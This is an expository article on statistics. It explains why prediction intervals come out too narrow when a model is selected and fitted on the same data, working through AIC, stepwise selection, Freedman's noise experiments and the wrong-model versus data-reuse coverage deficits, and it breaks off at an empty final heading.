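# Overconfident forecasts from choosing and fitting a model on the same data, and the remedies

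## Fitting, selecting and forecasting from one data set

In statistical forecasting, analysts use past values, such as a firm's monthly sales, to predict later values and to state how far off the predictions may be. They seldom know beforehand which mathematical model suits the data, so they usually try several, keep the one that fits best, estimate its constants from the same data, and use it to compute a range for the future value. These ranges are usually too narrow, so future values fall outside them more often than the stated probability allows. Statisticians have complained about this practice since at least the 1940s. Their remedies include repeating the whole search on resampled data and forecasting with several models at once.

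### Model structure and parameters

Suppose a firm has sales figures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the last $n$ months. One candidate model is a straight trend line,

$$x_t = a + bt + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Another is a first-order autoregression, in which each month's sales depend on the sales of the month before:

$$x_t = c + \phi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad |\phi| < 1.$$

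The model structure is the form of the equation, including which variables enter, how many past values (lags) it uses, and what distribution the noise has. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $\sigma$ are the parameters of the trend line, and $c$, $\phi$ and $\sigma$ are the parameters of the autoregression. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, writes a model as a pair $M = (S, \theta)$ of structure $S$ and parameters $\theta$, and stresses that the parameters have meaning only within a given structure. For example, the slope $b$ has no counterpart in the autoregression.

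Over a short record the two models may fit about equally well and yet give different forecasts. The trend forecast rises by $b$ every month, and sales scatter around it with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ at every horizon. The autoregressive forecast moves back towards a long-run mean of $c/(1-\phi)$, and its error variance $h$ months ahead is $\sigma^2(1-\phi^{2h})/(1-\phi^2)$, which grows with $h$ because each month's noise carries over into the next. With $\sigma = 10$ and $\phi = 0.8$, the standard deviation of the autoregressive error is 10 one month ahead and about 16 five months ahead, while the trend model with the same $\sigma$ gives 10 for both.

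Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes two models that plausibly fitted the past of a real series. One was a stationary autoregression, in which the series keeps returning to a fixed level, and the other was a non-stationary model with no such level. The non-stationary model gave much wider forecast ranges, which Chatfield judged more realistic because the series rose sharply near its end and the point forecasts were generally poor. The difference in width was far larger than parameter errors could produce.

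### Prediction intervals and coverage

A point forecast is a single-number prediction. Chatfield imagines a sales manager who asks for one target figure and no range, but still has to decide how much stock to make. The manager faces storage costs if the figure is too high and lost sales if it is too low. A prediction interval helps with that decision by giving a lower and an upper limit between which the future value should lie with a stated probability.

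Many textbooks and programs call this a confidence interval, but most statisticians reserve that term for a range meant to contain a fixed unknown quantity, such as the slope $b$. As data accumulate, a confidence interval for $b$ shrinks towards zero width, while a prediction interval for next month's sales stays at least as wide as the noise in a single month requires.

An interval's stated probability is its nominal coverage. Its actual coverage is how often intervals made by the same procedure contain their targets. If a procedure has 95% nominal and 80% actual coverage, its intervals miss four times as often as the user expects. The stated probability also applies to each future value separately. If a firm computed a separate 95% interval for each of the next twelve months and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 46%.

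Choosing a candidate and computing its interval from the same data can push actual coverage far below the nominal level. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a set of candidates with one noisy measurement each, picked the candidate with the highest measurement, and put the ordinary 90% confidence interval around it. When no candidate was truly better than the rest, the interval contained the chosen candidate's true value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 simulated data sets. The highest measurement tends to be one that noise has pushed up, so the interval sits too high. Coverage rose to 78% when the true differences were moderate and to 89% when they were large, because the best candidate then won almost every time and noise rarely affected the choice. These intervals are for a mean, so the figures do not carry over to forecasts, but the pattern is still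 relevant because coverage suffers most when the candidates are close.

### The standard interval and the errors it leaves out

Most prediction intervals in practice have the form

$$\hat{x}_n(h) \pm z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[e_n(h)]}.$$

Here $\hat{x}_n(h)$ is the point forecast made at time $n$ for $h$ steps ahead, $e_n(h) = x_{n+h} - \hat{x}_n(h)$ is the forecast error, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the normal quantile for nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the trend line forecasts sales of 200 with an error standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval runs from about 180 to 220. The formula assumes that the forecast is right on average and that the errors are normally distributed. Some authors replace $z$ with the slightly larger quantile of a t-distribution because the noise level is estimated. According to Chatfield, this makes little difference unless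 the series has fewer than about 20 observations.

The width of a prediction interval then depends on which errors the variance includes. The statistician Rob Hyndman lists four sources of forecast error in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), and the standard formula accounts for some of them more fully than others.

| Source of error | In the sales example | In the standard formula? |
|---|---|---|
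| Random noise | Sales scatter around the line even if the line is exactly right | Yes |
| Estimated parameters | The fitted slope differs from the true slope | Usually in regression, often not in time series |
| Choice of model | An autoregression may describe the series better than a line | No |
| Change after the data end | A competitor opens next spring | No |

The trend line shows how the parameter term enters. Regression theory gives

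$$\operatorname{Var}[e_n(h)] = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(n+h-\bar{t})^2}{\sum_t (t-\bar{t})^2}\right),$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the average of the time index. The 1 stands for next month's noise, and the other two terms come from estimating $a$ and $b$. One month ahead, these terms widen the interval by about 10% with 20 months of data and by 2% with 100. Time series formulas commonly omit such terms. They are what Chatfield calls "true-model" formulas: they give the error variance for a known model with known parameters, and the analyst then plugs in estimates. Chatfield finds this tolerable for most series, because the effect of parameter error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, though below about 50 observations it can matter, above all for models with many parameters and for long horizons.

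Other lists divide the sources of error more finely. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) separates uncertainty about a model's settings, such as the number of autoregressive terms, from uncertainty about whether that kind of model suited the past data at all. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), adds errors in measuring the current state of the economy, which carry forward into the forecast. Chatfield notes that when a model needs future values of other variables as inputs, the forecaster has to predict those too.

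Changes that occur after the data end are the hardest of these to put into a formula. Chatfield's examples are the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war, and he doubts that any method of computing intervals copes well with such breaks. By contrast, the analyst has some evidence about how uncertain the choice of model is, having compared the candidates and seen how close they came to one another. The standard formula for the interval leaves this evidence out.

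### Selection rules

A selection rule is a procedure for picking one model from the candidate set, the models under comparison. Adding a variable to a regression never worsens its fit to the same data, so choosing by fit alone would always select the largest model. Most rules therefore weigh closeness of fit against the number of parameters.

The Akaike information criterion, AIC, and the Bayesian information criterion, BIC, do this with a penalty. As Xu, Ferreira and Tegge (2025), in *What is in the model?*, define them,

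$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\ell + 2k, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = -2\ell + k\log n,$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters and $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) of the data under the model at its best-fitting parameter values. The analyst takes the model with the lowest score. With 100 observations, an extra parameter has to raise $\ell$ by more than 1 to lower AIC and by more than 2.3 to lower BIC, so BIC leads to the same model or a smaller one. The two have different aims. If one of the candidates is the true model, BIC will find it given enough data. Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, in the *Selecting predictors* section of their forecasting textbook, answer that a true model rarely if ever exists, and that even a true model need not forecast best once its parameters have to be estimated. They prefer AIC, a variant of it called AICc, or cross-validation.

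Mallows' $C_p$ is a rule for linear regression. For a subset of variables with $k$ coefficients it is

$$C_p = \frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{\hat\sigma^2} - n + 2k,$$

where RSS is the subset's residual sum of squares and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the noise variance estimated from the model with all the variables. It estimates the squared error of the subset's fitted values, in units of the noise variance, and the analyst again wants the lowest score. *Focused Relative Risk Information Criterion for Variable Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) shows that, apart from a constant and a minor difference in how one estimates the noise, $C_p$ ranks subsets as an approximation to AIC does.

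Stepwise selection adds or removes variables through a sequence of tests. The forward version starts with no variables and, at each step, adds the one that most improves the fit, provided its F-statistic (the drop in RSS relative to the remaining noise variance) exceeds a threshold. Backward elimination starts with every variable and removes the least useful, and the combined version does both. A conventional 5% test requires an F of about 4, whereas lowering $C_p$ requires only about 2, so the choice of threshold alone can change the model. People still use stepwise methods because comparing every subset of variables soon becomes impossible. With $p$ possible variables there are $2^p$ subsets, which is 64 for six variables and about $10^{15}$ for fifty. But as Xu and colleagues point out, a step-by-step search can stop at a model that no single change improves, even though a better one exists.

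Cross-validation measures a model's predictive accuracy directly. In the leave-one-out form that Efron and Gong (1983) describe, the analyst deletes each observation in turn, refits the model to the rest, measures its error in predicting the deleted value, and averages the errors. To select a model, the analyst takes the candidate with the lowest average error. A common mistake is to cross-validate only the final model, after using the full data set to help choose it. Fox and Monette (2026), in *Cross-validating model selection*, call the result intrinsically misleading, because the supposedly unseen observation has already influenced the choice.

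Whichever rule the analyst uses, it selects one model. Suppose the trend line has an AIC of 412.3 and the autoregression has an AIC of 412.9. The analyst chooses the trend line and computes its interval, which would be the same if the autoregression's AIC were 460. An interval computed as if the analyst had fixed the model before seeing the data is called a naive interval.

### The complaint

The economist Tjalling Koopmans wrote in 1949 that researchers constantly take hints from the data about which hypotheses to test on those same data, while knowing that this affects the confidence the test deserves. In econometrics, Leamer (1978) devoted a book, *Specification Searches*, to the gap between textbook statistics and what researchers do with nonexperimental data. He distinguished six kinds of search and worked out how each affects inference. He later joined Draper, Hodges and colleagues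 (1987) in writing *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, a funding proposal for methods that would carry doubt about the model through to the final conclusion.

Analysts used the variable-selection routines in the standard statistical packages to find a well-fitting subset and then reported an ordinary measure of quality for it, such as $R^2$ or $C_p$. The best-known phrase about this practice is from Breiman (1992), who wrote in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression* that it "has long been a quiet scandal in the statistical community". Mallows had already pointed out in 1973 that the derivation of $C_p$ holds only if the choice of subset does not depend on the data.

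In 1995, Draper and Chatfield each turned the complaint into an argument about forecasts. Draper argues that an analyst who searches the data for a single best structure $S^*$ does so because the structure is uncertain, and that "the very fact of this search" is evidence of that uncertainty. The analyst then proceeds as if $S^*$ were known to be correct, giving it probability one and every other structure probability zero. Draper's remedy is to spread the probability over several structures and average their forecasts. In *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, Chatfield (1995) describes analysts who repeatedly formulate, fit and check a model on the same data, and names prediction intervals that are too narrow among the results. He thinks doubt about the model is likely to be more serious than the sources of error to which statisticians have given far more attention.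 In the 1998 chapter he calls the practice illogical, because an analyst who searches a wide class of models effectively admits not knowing the true one, then forecasts as though it had been known all along.

A forecaster could avoid this problem by choosing the model before looking at the data. Sometimes the way the data arose makes this reasonable, as in Draper's example of randomised experiments, but even there the distribution of the errors usually remains uncertain. For a sales series or an oil price, the past record is often most of the information the forecaster has. Neufeld and colleagues find that choosing and fitting a model on the same data is still common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. They suggest that statisticians may also be to blame, since introductory textbooks teach the classical formulas alongside stepwise selection without stressing that the selection invalidates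 them.

Despite his criticism, Chatfield still recommended the standard formula for reasonably well-behaved series because it was simple. He advised using 90% or 80% intervals instead of 95%, and telling the user plainly that the interval assumes a correctly identified model and a future like the past. He thought the alternatives were somewhat better calibrated in general, but often not worth the extra work.

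## How a search for the best fit understates forecast error

Chatfield's advice to keep the standard formula makes sense only if a search does limited damage to it. A prediction interval takes its width from the residual variance and its centre from the fitted coefficients, and a search distorts both. A variable can fit well because it matters or because the noise in this data set happens to line up with it. In the second case, including the variable removes some of the noise from the residuals, so the estimated variance is too small. The same noise also affects the variable's coefficient, which shifts the forecast in a direction that future observations will not follow.

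### Fifty observations of pure noise

An example shows the size of both effects. An analyst has 50 observations $y_i$, independent and normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and 40 predictors unrelated to them. The predictors are orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated with one another in the sample, and the squared values of each sum to 50. The analyst keeps the five predictors that fit best and estimates their coefficients by least squares, with no intercept.

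With orthogonal predictors, each coefficient is the same whichever other predictors are in the model:

$$\hat\beta_j = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} x_{ij}\,y_i .$$

The true coefficient is zero, so $\hat\beta_j$ is pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{50}$. Including predictor $j$ lowers the residual sum of squares by $50\hat\beta_j^2$, which equals $\sigma^2 z_j^2$ for a standard normal $z_j$. Since $z_j^2$ has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, its mean is 1. If the analyst had chosen five predictors before seeing the data, including them would have lowered the sum by $5\sigma^2$ on average.

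The five best predictors lower it by much more. One chi-square value in eight exceeds 2.35, and those values average about 4.0, so the top five of 40 should sum to roughly 20. Allowing for variation in the cutoff between data sets lowers the expected sum to 19.4.

The residual sum of squares averages $50\sigma^2$ with no predictors and $30.6\sigma^2$ with the five best. The usual variance estimate divides by $50 - 5 = 45$ and so averages $0.68\sigma^2$, about two thirds of the true value. If the five predictors had been chosen beforehand, the residual sum of squares would average $45\sigma^2$ and the estimate would correctly average $\sigma^2$.

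The true mean is zero, so on new data the fitted part of the model is all error. Its square, averaged over the 50 predictor settings, is the sum of the five $\hat\beta_j^2$, or $19.4\sigma^2/50 = 0.39\sigma^2$. Adding the new observation's noise variance, $\sigma^2$, gives a real error variance of $1.39\sigma^2$.

The regression formula, which allows for five estimated coefficients, gives a variance of $0.68\sigma^2 \times (1 + 5/50) = 0.75\sigma^2$. A nominal 95% interval therefore extends $1.96\sqrt{0.75}\,\sigma = 1.70\sigma$ either side of the forecast. The real errors have a standard deviation of $1.18\sigma$, so the interval reaches 1.44 standard deviations each way. It contains about 85% of new observations (86% with the t quantile of 2.01 in place of 1.96) and misses about three times as often as the analyst expects.

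The intervals here lose more coverage from being too narrow than from being badly centred. If the variance estimate were too small but the coefficients no worse than those of five predictors chosen in advance, coverage would be about 89%. With a correct variance estimate and the inflated coefficients, it would be about 92%. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) isolates the effect of narrowness in a different setting, where an investigator has four valid analyses of the same comparison and reports the one with the smallest standard error. This choice does not bias the estimate, but coverage falls from 95% to 92.1% when the sample-size parameter $m$ is 20, and to 94.1% when it is 200. These figures assume that the four standard errors are independent. In practice they would be positively correlated, so coverage would fall less.

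The fitted model also looks good by standard measures. The five noise predictors explain about 39% of the variation in $y$, and the F-statistic for the whole regression is about 5.7, above the conventional 5% threshold of 2.4.

### More candidates, same model size

The final model has five predictors whether the analyst tried five or forty. Repeating the calculation with fewer candidate predictors shows how much the understatement of forecast error depends on the ones the analyst discarded.

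| Candidates tried | Expected sum of the five largest | Estimated variance (true value 1) | Real error variance | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 95% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.91 | 1.18 | 93% |
| 20 | 14.0 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 90% |
| 40 | 19.4 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 85% |

A reader cannot tell from the printed output of the final regression which row applies. More data reduce the problem, and with 200 observations and 40 candidates, coverage is back to about 93%. The ratio of candidates to observations is a rough guide to the risk. In *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992) found that for forward stepwise selection among unrelated variables, the underestimated variance becomes a practical concern once that ratio exceeds 0.25.

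The same decline appears in medical statistics. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) examines the practice of developing several scores of patients' other illnesses and reporting the one that predicts best. One interval for the gain in accuracy had adequate coverage with a single candidate score, but its coverage fell to 70% with 100 candidates.

### Optimism

Optimism is the amount by which a model's fit to its own data overstates its accuracy on new data. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, gives an identity that holds for any fitting procedure when the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If $y'$ is a fresh set of responses at the same predictor values and $\hat y$ is the fit to the original data, then

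$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y' - \hat y\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 = 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}, \qquad \mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i).$$

The covariance measures how closely each fitted value follows the noise in its own observation. For a regression on $k$ variables that the analyst chose beforehand, the degrees of freedom are exactly $k$, which is why $C_p$ adds $2k$. For a regression on the best $k$ of a set of orthogonal noise predictors, the degrees of freedom equal the expected sum of the $k$ largest chi-square values, according to a 1998 result by Ye that Tibshirani cites.

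In the example, the five coefficients therefore count as 19.4 degrees of freedom. The identity gives an expected error on new data of $30.6 + 2 \times 19.4 = 69.4$ in units of $\sigma^2$, or 1.39 per observation, as before. The $C_p$ penalty for five coefficients is only 10, not 38.8, so an analyst who reads the winning $C_p$ as an estimate of accuracy will greatly underestimate the error on new data.

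Letting the rule decide how many variables to keep does not remove the problem. Suppose a predictor enters whenever its coefficient is more than $\tau$ standard errors from zero. For $p$ orthogonal noise predictors, Tibshirani's formula makes the degrees of freedom the expected number of selected variables plus an extra

$$2p\,\tau\,\phi(\tau),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Tibshirani calls this extra amount the search degrees of freedom. With a known noise variance, AIC and $C_p$ both correspond to $\tau = \sqrt2$. Each noise predictor then has a 16% chance of entering and uses 0.57 degrees of freedom on average. Forty of them give a model with about six variables that behaves as if it had 23.

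When some variables have real effects, the extra term in the formula depends on the distance between each true coefficient and the threshold. It is largest for effects near the threshold and vanishes for effects so strong that their variables always enter the model. It is also zero if the rule keeps every variable or none, because then there is no search.

Exact formulas exist only for orthogonal predictors, but the search also adds degrees of freedom when predictors are correlated. In one of Tibshirani's simulations, with 20 observations and 10 correlated predictors, best-subset selection kept a little under three variables on average but used about nine degrees of freedom. *Excess Optimism* (2016) shows that, for any set of predictors, the search in the penalised form of best-subset selection adds between 0 and 2.29 degrees of freedom per candidate predictor.

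A method that selects variables can avoid this problem if it also shrinks their coefficients. The lasso is a form of regression that pulls all coefficients towards zero and sets some to exactly zero. The degrees of freedom of its fitted values equal the expected number of variables it keeps, because the shrinkage exactly offsets the search. This no longer holds if an analyst uses the lasso only to choose variables and then refits them by least squares, which removes the shrinkage.

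Ordinary intervals computed after a lasso selection can still have poor coverage. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) examined intervals with 90% nominal coverage for the Cox model, a standard regression model for survival times, and found actual coverage below 80% in 29 of 32 simulated settings. The shortfall was modest with few candidate variables and substantial with many.

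### Coefficients that are too large

Inflation affects real but weak variables as well as worthless ones. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, simulated data sets of 40 observations in which one variable had a true coefficient of 0.05 and seven others had true coefficients of zero. They ran stepwise selection with a 15% threshold for entry and removal, the default in the SAS software. When the procedure kept the weak variable, its coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times its true value.

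The selection threshold explains the average estimate of 0.168. With 40 observations and a noise variance of 1, the coefficient has a standard error of about 0.16, so an estimate has to be at least 0.23 from zero to pass. Because the true effect is 0.05, the variable passes only when noise shifts its estimate by at least 0.18. Some of the estimates that pass are negative, which is why the average is below 0.23. Stepwise selection kept this variable in few data sets, but the estimate was badly wrong in each of them.

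Both effects reduce the coverage of confidence intervals. In the same simulations, Lukacs and colleagues also generated 20 predictors with no effect and computed a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient that stepwise selection kept. Only 41.9% of these intervals contained the true value, zero. If the p-values had been valid, two thirds of the variables that passed the 15% threshold would have had p-values between 5% and 15%, and their intervals would have contained zero. The search must therefore have made the p-values too small as well. With a 5% threshold, coverage would be zero, because a variable stays in the model only when its 95% interval excludes zero.

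### When the selected model contains the true one

*On overfitting and post-selection uncertainty assessments* (Hong, Kuffner and Martin, 2017) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the variance estimate falls. The proof does not require orthogonal predictors or pure noise. The setting is a linear regression with $n$ observations and a true model of $s$ variables. The selection rule minimises $n\log(\mathrm{RSS}) + c \times (\text{number of variables})$, where $c = 2$ gives AIC and $c = \log n$ gives BIC. The rule overfits when it chooses a model that contains all $s$ true variables and $d$ others.

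The larger model always has the smaller RSS, but that alone does not settle the matter, because the variance estimate divides RSS by the residual degrees of freedom, and these fall too, from $n-s-1$ to $n-s-d-1$. Let $r$ be the proportion by which the extra variables reduce RSS. The variance estimate falls exactly when $r > d/(n-s-1)$. The rule prefers the larger model only when $r > 1 - e^{-cd/n}$. So if

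$$1 - e^{-cd/n} > \frac{d}{n-s-1},$$

any extra variables good enough to satisfy the rule are also enough to push the variance estimate below the one from the true model.

For $n = 50$, $s = 3$ and one extra variable, AIC admits the variable only if it reduces the residual sum of squares by at least 3.9%. The variance estimate falls if the reduction is more than 2.2%, so any variable that AIC admits also lowers the variance estimate. The same is true whenever $n$ is much larger than the number of candidates.

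The theorem's condition requires a penalty that is heavy enough. With $c = 1$ in the same example, a variable could enter by removing 2.0% of RSS, and the variance estimate would rise slightly. A heavier penalty, such as BIC's, makes overfitting rarer, but each extra variable that enters must remove more of the RSS (at least 7.5% here).

Hong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 50 observations and ten correlated candidate variables. Three of the variables had real effects, with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3. AIC selected all three every time, and often some irrelevant ones too. In the overfitted cases, the standard deviation estimated from the true model was on average 1.06 times the one from the selected model. Nominal 95% confidence intervals for the mean response covered it about 86% of the time. The 6% error in the standard deviation would by itself leave coverage near 94%.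 Most of the remaining loss presumably comes from the spurious coefficients, which put the intervals in the wrong place.

Bad centring affects intervals for a single future observation less, because the noise in that observation makes up most of their width. *On Prediction of Future Insurance Claims When the Model Is Uncertain* (Hong, Kuffner and Martin, 2018) examined such intervals for actuaries, again with 50 observations and three real effects among ten candidate variables. Intervals from the AIC-selected model were somewhat shorter than those from the true model and covered too little. A bootstrap correction did slightly worse. Intervals from the full model, with all ten variables, had the right coverage and were up to 10% longer than those from the true model.

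Hong and colleagues therefore advise actuaries to skip selection and use every variable when they need valid predictions. This is good advice for ten candidates and 50 observations, but the prediction intervals widen as the number of candidates approaches the sample size. In the noise example, a regression on all 40 predictors leaves ten residual degrees of freedom and needs an interval of about $\pm 3.0\sigma$, whereas an analyst who ignored the predictors would need only $\pm 2\sigma$. With more candidates than observations, the full model cannot be fitted, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

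The theorem applies only to models that include every real effect. A search can also drop a real effect, which lowers coverage for a different reason.

### Experiments on noise

The statistician David Freedman published the classic demonstration in 1983, in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations*. Freedman generated 100 rows of random numbers in 51 columns, treated one column as the response, and regressed it on the other 50. He then kept only the predictors that were significant at the 25% level and fit the regression again. Lukacs and colleagues endorse Freedman's conclusion that careless use of routine methods produces regressions that seem to explain a great deal when there are many unrelated variables and the analyst has no firm idea beforehand of which belong in the model.

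Freedman had computing power for only ten repetitions. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, reran the experiment 1,000 times, with these averages:

| | All 50 predictors | After screening at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F-statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the regression | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The first regression, with 50 noise predictors and 100 observations, should give an $R^2$ of about one half, and the F-test correctly shows no significant relationship. A lenient screen then leaves 12 or 13 predictors on average. That many predictors chosen beforehand would explain about 12.5% of the variation, but the screened ones explain 31%. Because the F-test doesn't account for the screening, the second regression is significant at the 5% level on average, even though all the predictors are noise.

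The problem is worse when there are more predictors than observations, which is common in finance. Foster and Stine (2006), in *Honest Confidence Intervals for the Error Variance in Stepwise Regression*, modelled 48 monthly returns on McDonald's stock using the return on the S&P 500 index and 50 variables made of random numbers. Stepwise selection kept 17 variables, 16 of them random, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 and a residual standard deviation of 0.030. The 16 random variables add errors to the model's forecasts with a standard deviation of about 0.096, three times the residual standard deviation. Predicting the average return every month would have been more accurate, since the returns had a standard deviation of only 0.079.

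Foster and Stine also calculated a 95% upper limit for the standard deviation of the noise. The usual limit was 0.038, but allowing for a search over every possible set of 17 variables raised it to 0.135. This allowance is deliberately conservative because it treats the many overlapping models as if they were separate chances to find a good fit.

Variable selection is usually one of several choices that an analyst makes with the data. In a 1991 simulation described by Draper, Adams compared 114 regression strategies that differed in whether they rejected outliers, selected variables by stepwise testing or $C_p$, transformed the predictors, or transformed the response. The data sets had 10 to 70 observations and 5 to 30 predictors, with correlations between predictors of up to 0.75 and errors that ranged from normal to extremely heavy-tailed.

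In every data set the response was unrelated to the predictors, so the p-value for $R^2$ should have averaged 0.5. Every strategy that selected variables produced an average below 0.01, and the strategy that exploited the data most freely produced one well below 0.001. These results are p-values rather than forecast errors, and they come from small data sets with no signal, where searching does the most harm. They still bear on forecasts because the F-statistic and the prediction interval use the same estimate of residual variance. When a search makes that estimate too small, the F-statistic is too large and the interval is too narrow. Draper found it disquieting that some of the worst strategies closely resembled the model-building advice in standard textbooks.

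## Reusing the data and choosing the wrong model as separate causes

Coverage falls in the searches among noise predictors even though no selected model is false. A regression that includes useless predictors is still correct, because their true coefficients are zero. But if a search drops a variable that matters, the analyst computes the interval from a false model. Fitting the selected model to fresh data would remove the effect of reusing the data but would not restore the missing variable. The choice of remedy therefore depends on which cause does more damage.

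### An imaginary second data set

Kabaila and Mainzer (2017), in *Two sources of poor coverage of confidence intervals after model selection*, separate the causes with a thought experiment. An analyst selects a model using the data $Y$ and computes the usual interval $K$ from the same data. The analyst then receives a replicate $Y^*$, a second data set from the same process with the same predictor values but new noise. The analyst fits the model selected with $Y$ to $Y^*$ and computes a second interval, $K^*$.

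Both intervals depend on the same choice of model, right or wrong, but only $K$ reuses the data that made the choice. If $\theta$ is the quantity of interest and $1-\alpha$ the nominal coverage, then

$$P(\theta \in K) = (1-\alpha) - D_{wm} - D_{rd},$$

$$D_{wm} = (1-\alpha) - P(\theta \in K^*), \qquad D_{rd} = P(\theta \in K^*) - P(\theta \in K).$$

The wrong-model deficit $D_{wm}$ is the coverage lost even with the genie's data. The reuse deficit $D_{rd}$ is the further loss from using the real data instead. The two deficits sum to the total coverage loss for any selection rule, but their sizes depend on the problem.

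### One doubtful variable

Kabaila and Mainzer calculate both deficits for a choice between two nested linear regressions, where one is a special case of the other. The quantity $\theta$ is a combination of regression coefficients, so $K$ and $K^*$ are confidence intervals, not prediction intervals.

Suppose a firm regresses its sales on advertising and price, and wants an interval for the effect of advertising, $\theta$. It is unsure whether price belongs in the model, so it runs a t test of whether the price coefficient, $\tau$, is zero. If the test rejects zero, the firm keeps price and uses the interval $I$ from the full model. Otherwise it drops price and uses the interval $J$ from the smaller model.

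The result depends largely on $\gamma$, the true price coefficient divided by the standard error of its estimate, and $\rho$, the correlation between the estimates of the price and advertising effects. This correlation is strong if the firm usually advertised when it cut prices, because it is then hard to tell from the data which of the two raised sales.

When the firm drops price from the model, the advertising coefficient absorbs part of the price effect. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 2$, this biases the estimate by $\rho\gamma = 1.6$ of the full model's standard errors. The interval $J$ is also only $\sqrt{1-\rho^2} = 0.6$ times as wide as $I$, so the bias is 2.7 of the smaller model's standard errors. As a result, $J$ contains the true advertising effect only 24% of the time.

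The firm suffers this loss only when the test drops price, so

$$D_{wm} = P(\text{price dropped}) \times \big[(1-\alpha) - P(\theta \in J)\big].$$

Dropping a tiny price effect does little harm, and the test almost never drops a large one, so the damage comes from effects in between. The table uses Kabaila and Mainzer's formulas for a 95% interval, a 10% test and $\rho = 0.8$, treating the noise variance as known to simplify the arithmetic. The deficits are in percentage points, and rounding causes small discrepancies.

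| $\gamma$ | Price dropped | Coverage of $J$ | Wrong-model deficit | Reuse deficit | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% | 0 | 2.6 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 74% | 73% | 15.9 | 1.4 | 77.7% |
| 2 | 36% | 24% | 25.6 | −0.7 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 9% | 2% | 8.1 | −1.5 | 88.4% |
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 0.9 | −0.5 | 94.6% |

When price has no effect, both models are correct and the whole 2.6-point loss in coverage comes from reusing the data. At $\gamma = 2$, using the wrong model lowers coverage by 25.6 points, while reuse raises it slightly. The test drops price mostly when noise has pulled the price estimate towards zero, and in those data sets the full-model interval would have missed more than 5% of the time. The full-model intervals that the firm uses therefore cover a little more than 95%.

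Kabaila and Mainzer repeated the calculation for 216 combinations of sample size, correlation, nominal coverage and test size. Wherever the lowest coverage over all values of $\gamma$ was far below nominal, the wrong-model deficit was the main cause. When $\rho = 0$, there was practically no loss of coverage, because dropping one variable then leaves the estimate of the other unchanged.

Selection methods other than t tests can also lead to poor coverage. In *Upper bounds on the minimum coverage probability of confidence intervals in regression*, Kabaila and Giri (2007) derived an upper bound on the minimum coverage of the naive interval after selection by AIC, BIC, $C_p$, adjusted $R^2$ or t tests. An analyst can compute this bound for a given set of predictors, and a low value is enough to show that the interval is unsafe.

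### Many useless predictors

In the noise searches, by contrast, the shortfall in coverage comes entirely from reusing the data. When no predictor has any effect, every model in the candidate set contains the truth, so an interval from the replicate has its nominal coverage and the wrong-model deficit is zero. If the analyst in the example with 40 noise predictors refitted the five winners to fresh data, the 95% interval would have 95% coverage instead of 85%.

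The same holds for significance tests. García Rasines's lecture slides, *Selective Inference*, include a simulation in which forward stepwise selection by AIC searched 20 noise predictors with 80 observations. About 35% of the selected coefficients were significant at the 5% level, compared with the 5% that would be significant on a replicate dataset. The simulation by Hong and colleagues is also a case of data reuse alone, since AIC never dropped a real effect.

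These results are compatible with Kabaila and Mainzer's because a search over 40 variables offers far more opportunity to fit noise than a single test of one variable, where reuse lowers coverage by at most a few points. Choosing a wrong model requires a real effect that is weak enough for the rule to miss and correlated with the quantity of interest. Forecasters often have both many candidate variables and some weak real effects, and then reusing the data and choosing a wrong model are both likely to lower coverage noticeably.

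If reuse is the main cause, choosing the model on one part of the data and computing the interval from the rest restores the coverage. Hurvich and Tsai suggested this in 1990, and proposed using only a small part for the choice to keep the interval reasonably narrow. Kabaila and Mainzer conclude that splitting would not help in their setting. A real split provides less data than the genie's replicate, which is a second data set of full size. In the advertising example with $\gamma = 2$, choosing on one half and estimating on the other gives coverage of about 70%, the same as before, with intervals about 40% wider.

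Kabaila and Mainzer expect more from averaging over the models, which avoids putting all the weight on a single model that may be wrong. Averaging does not guarantee coverage either. *Upper bounds on the minimum coverage probability of model averaged tail area* (2017) advises against using one model-averaged interval with BIC-based weights when some of the relevant correlations are strong, unless the number of parameters is close to the number of observations.

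### Why the interval cannot simply be corrected

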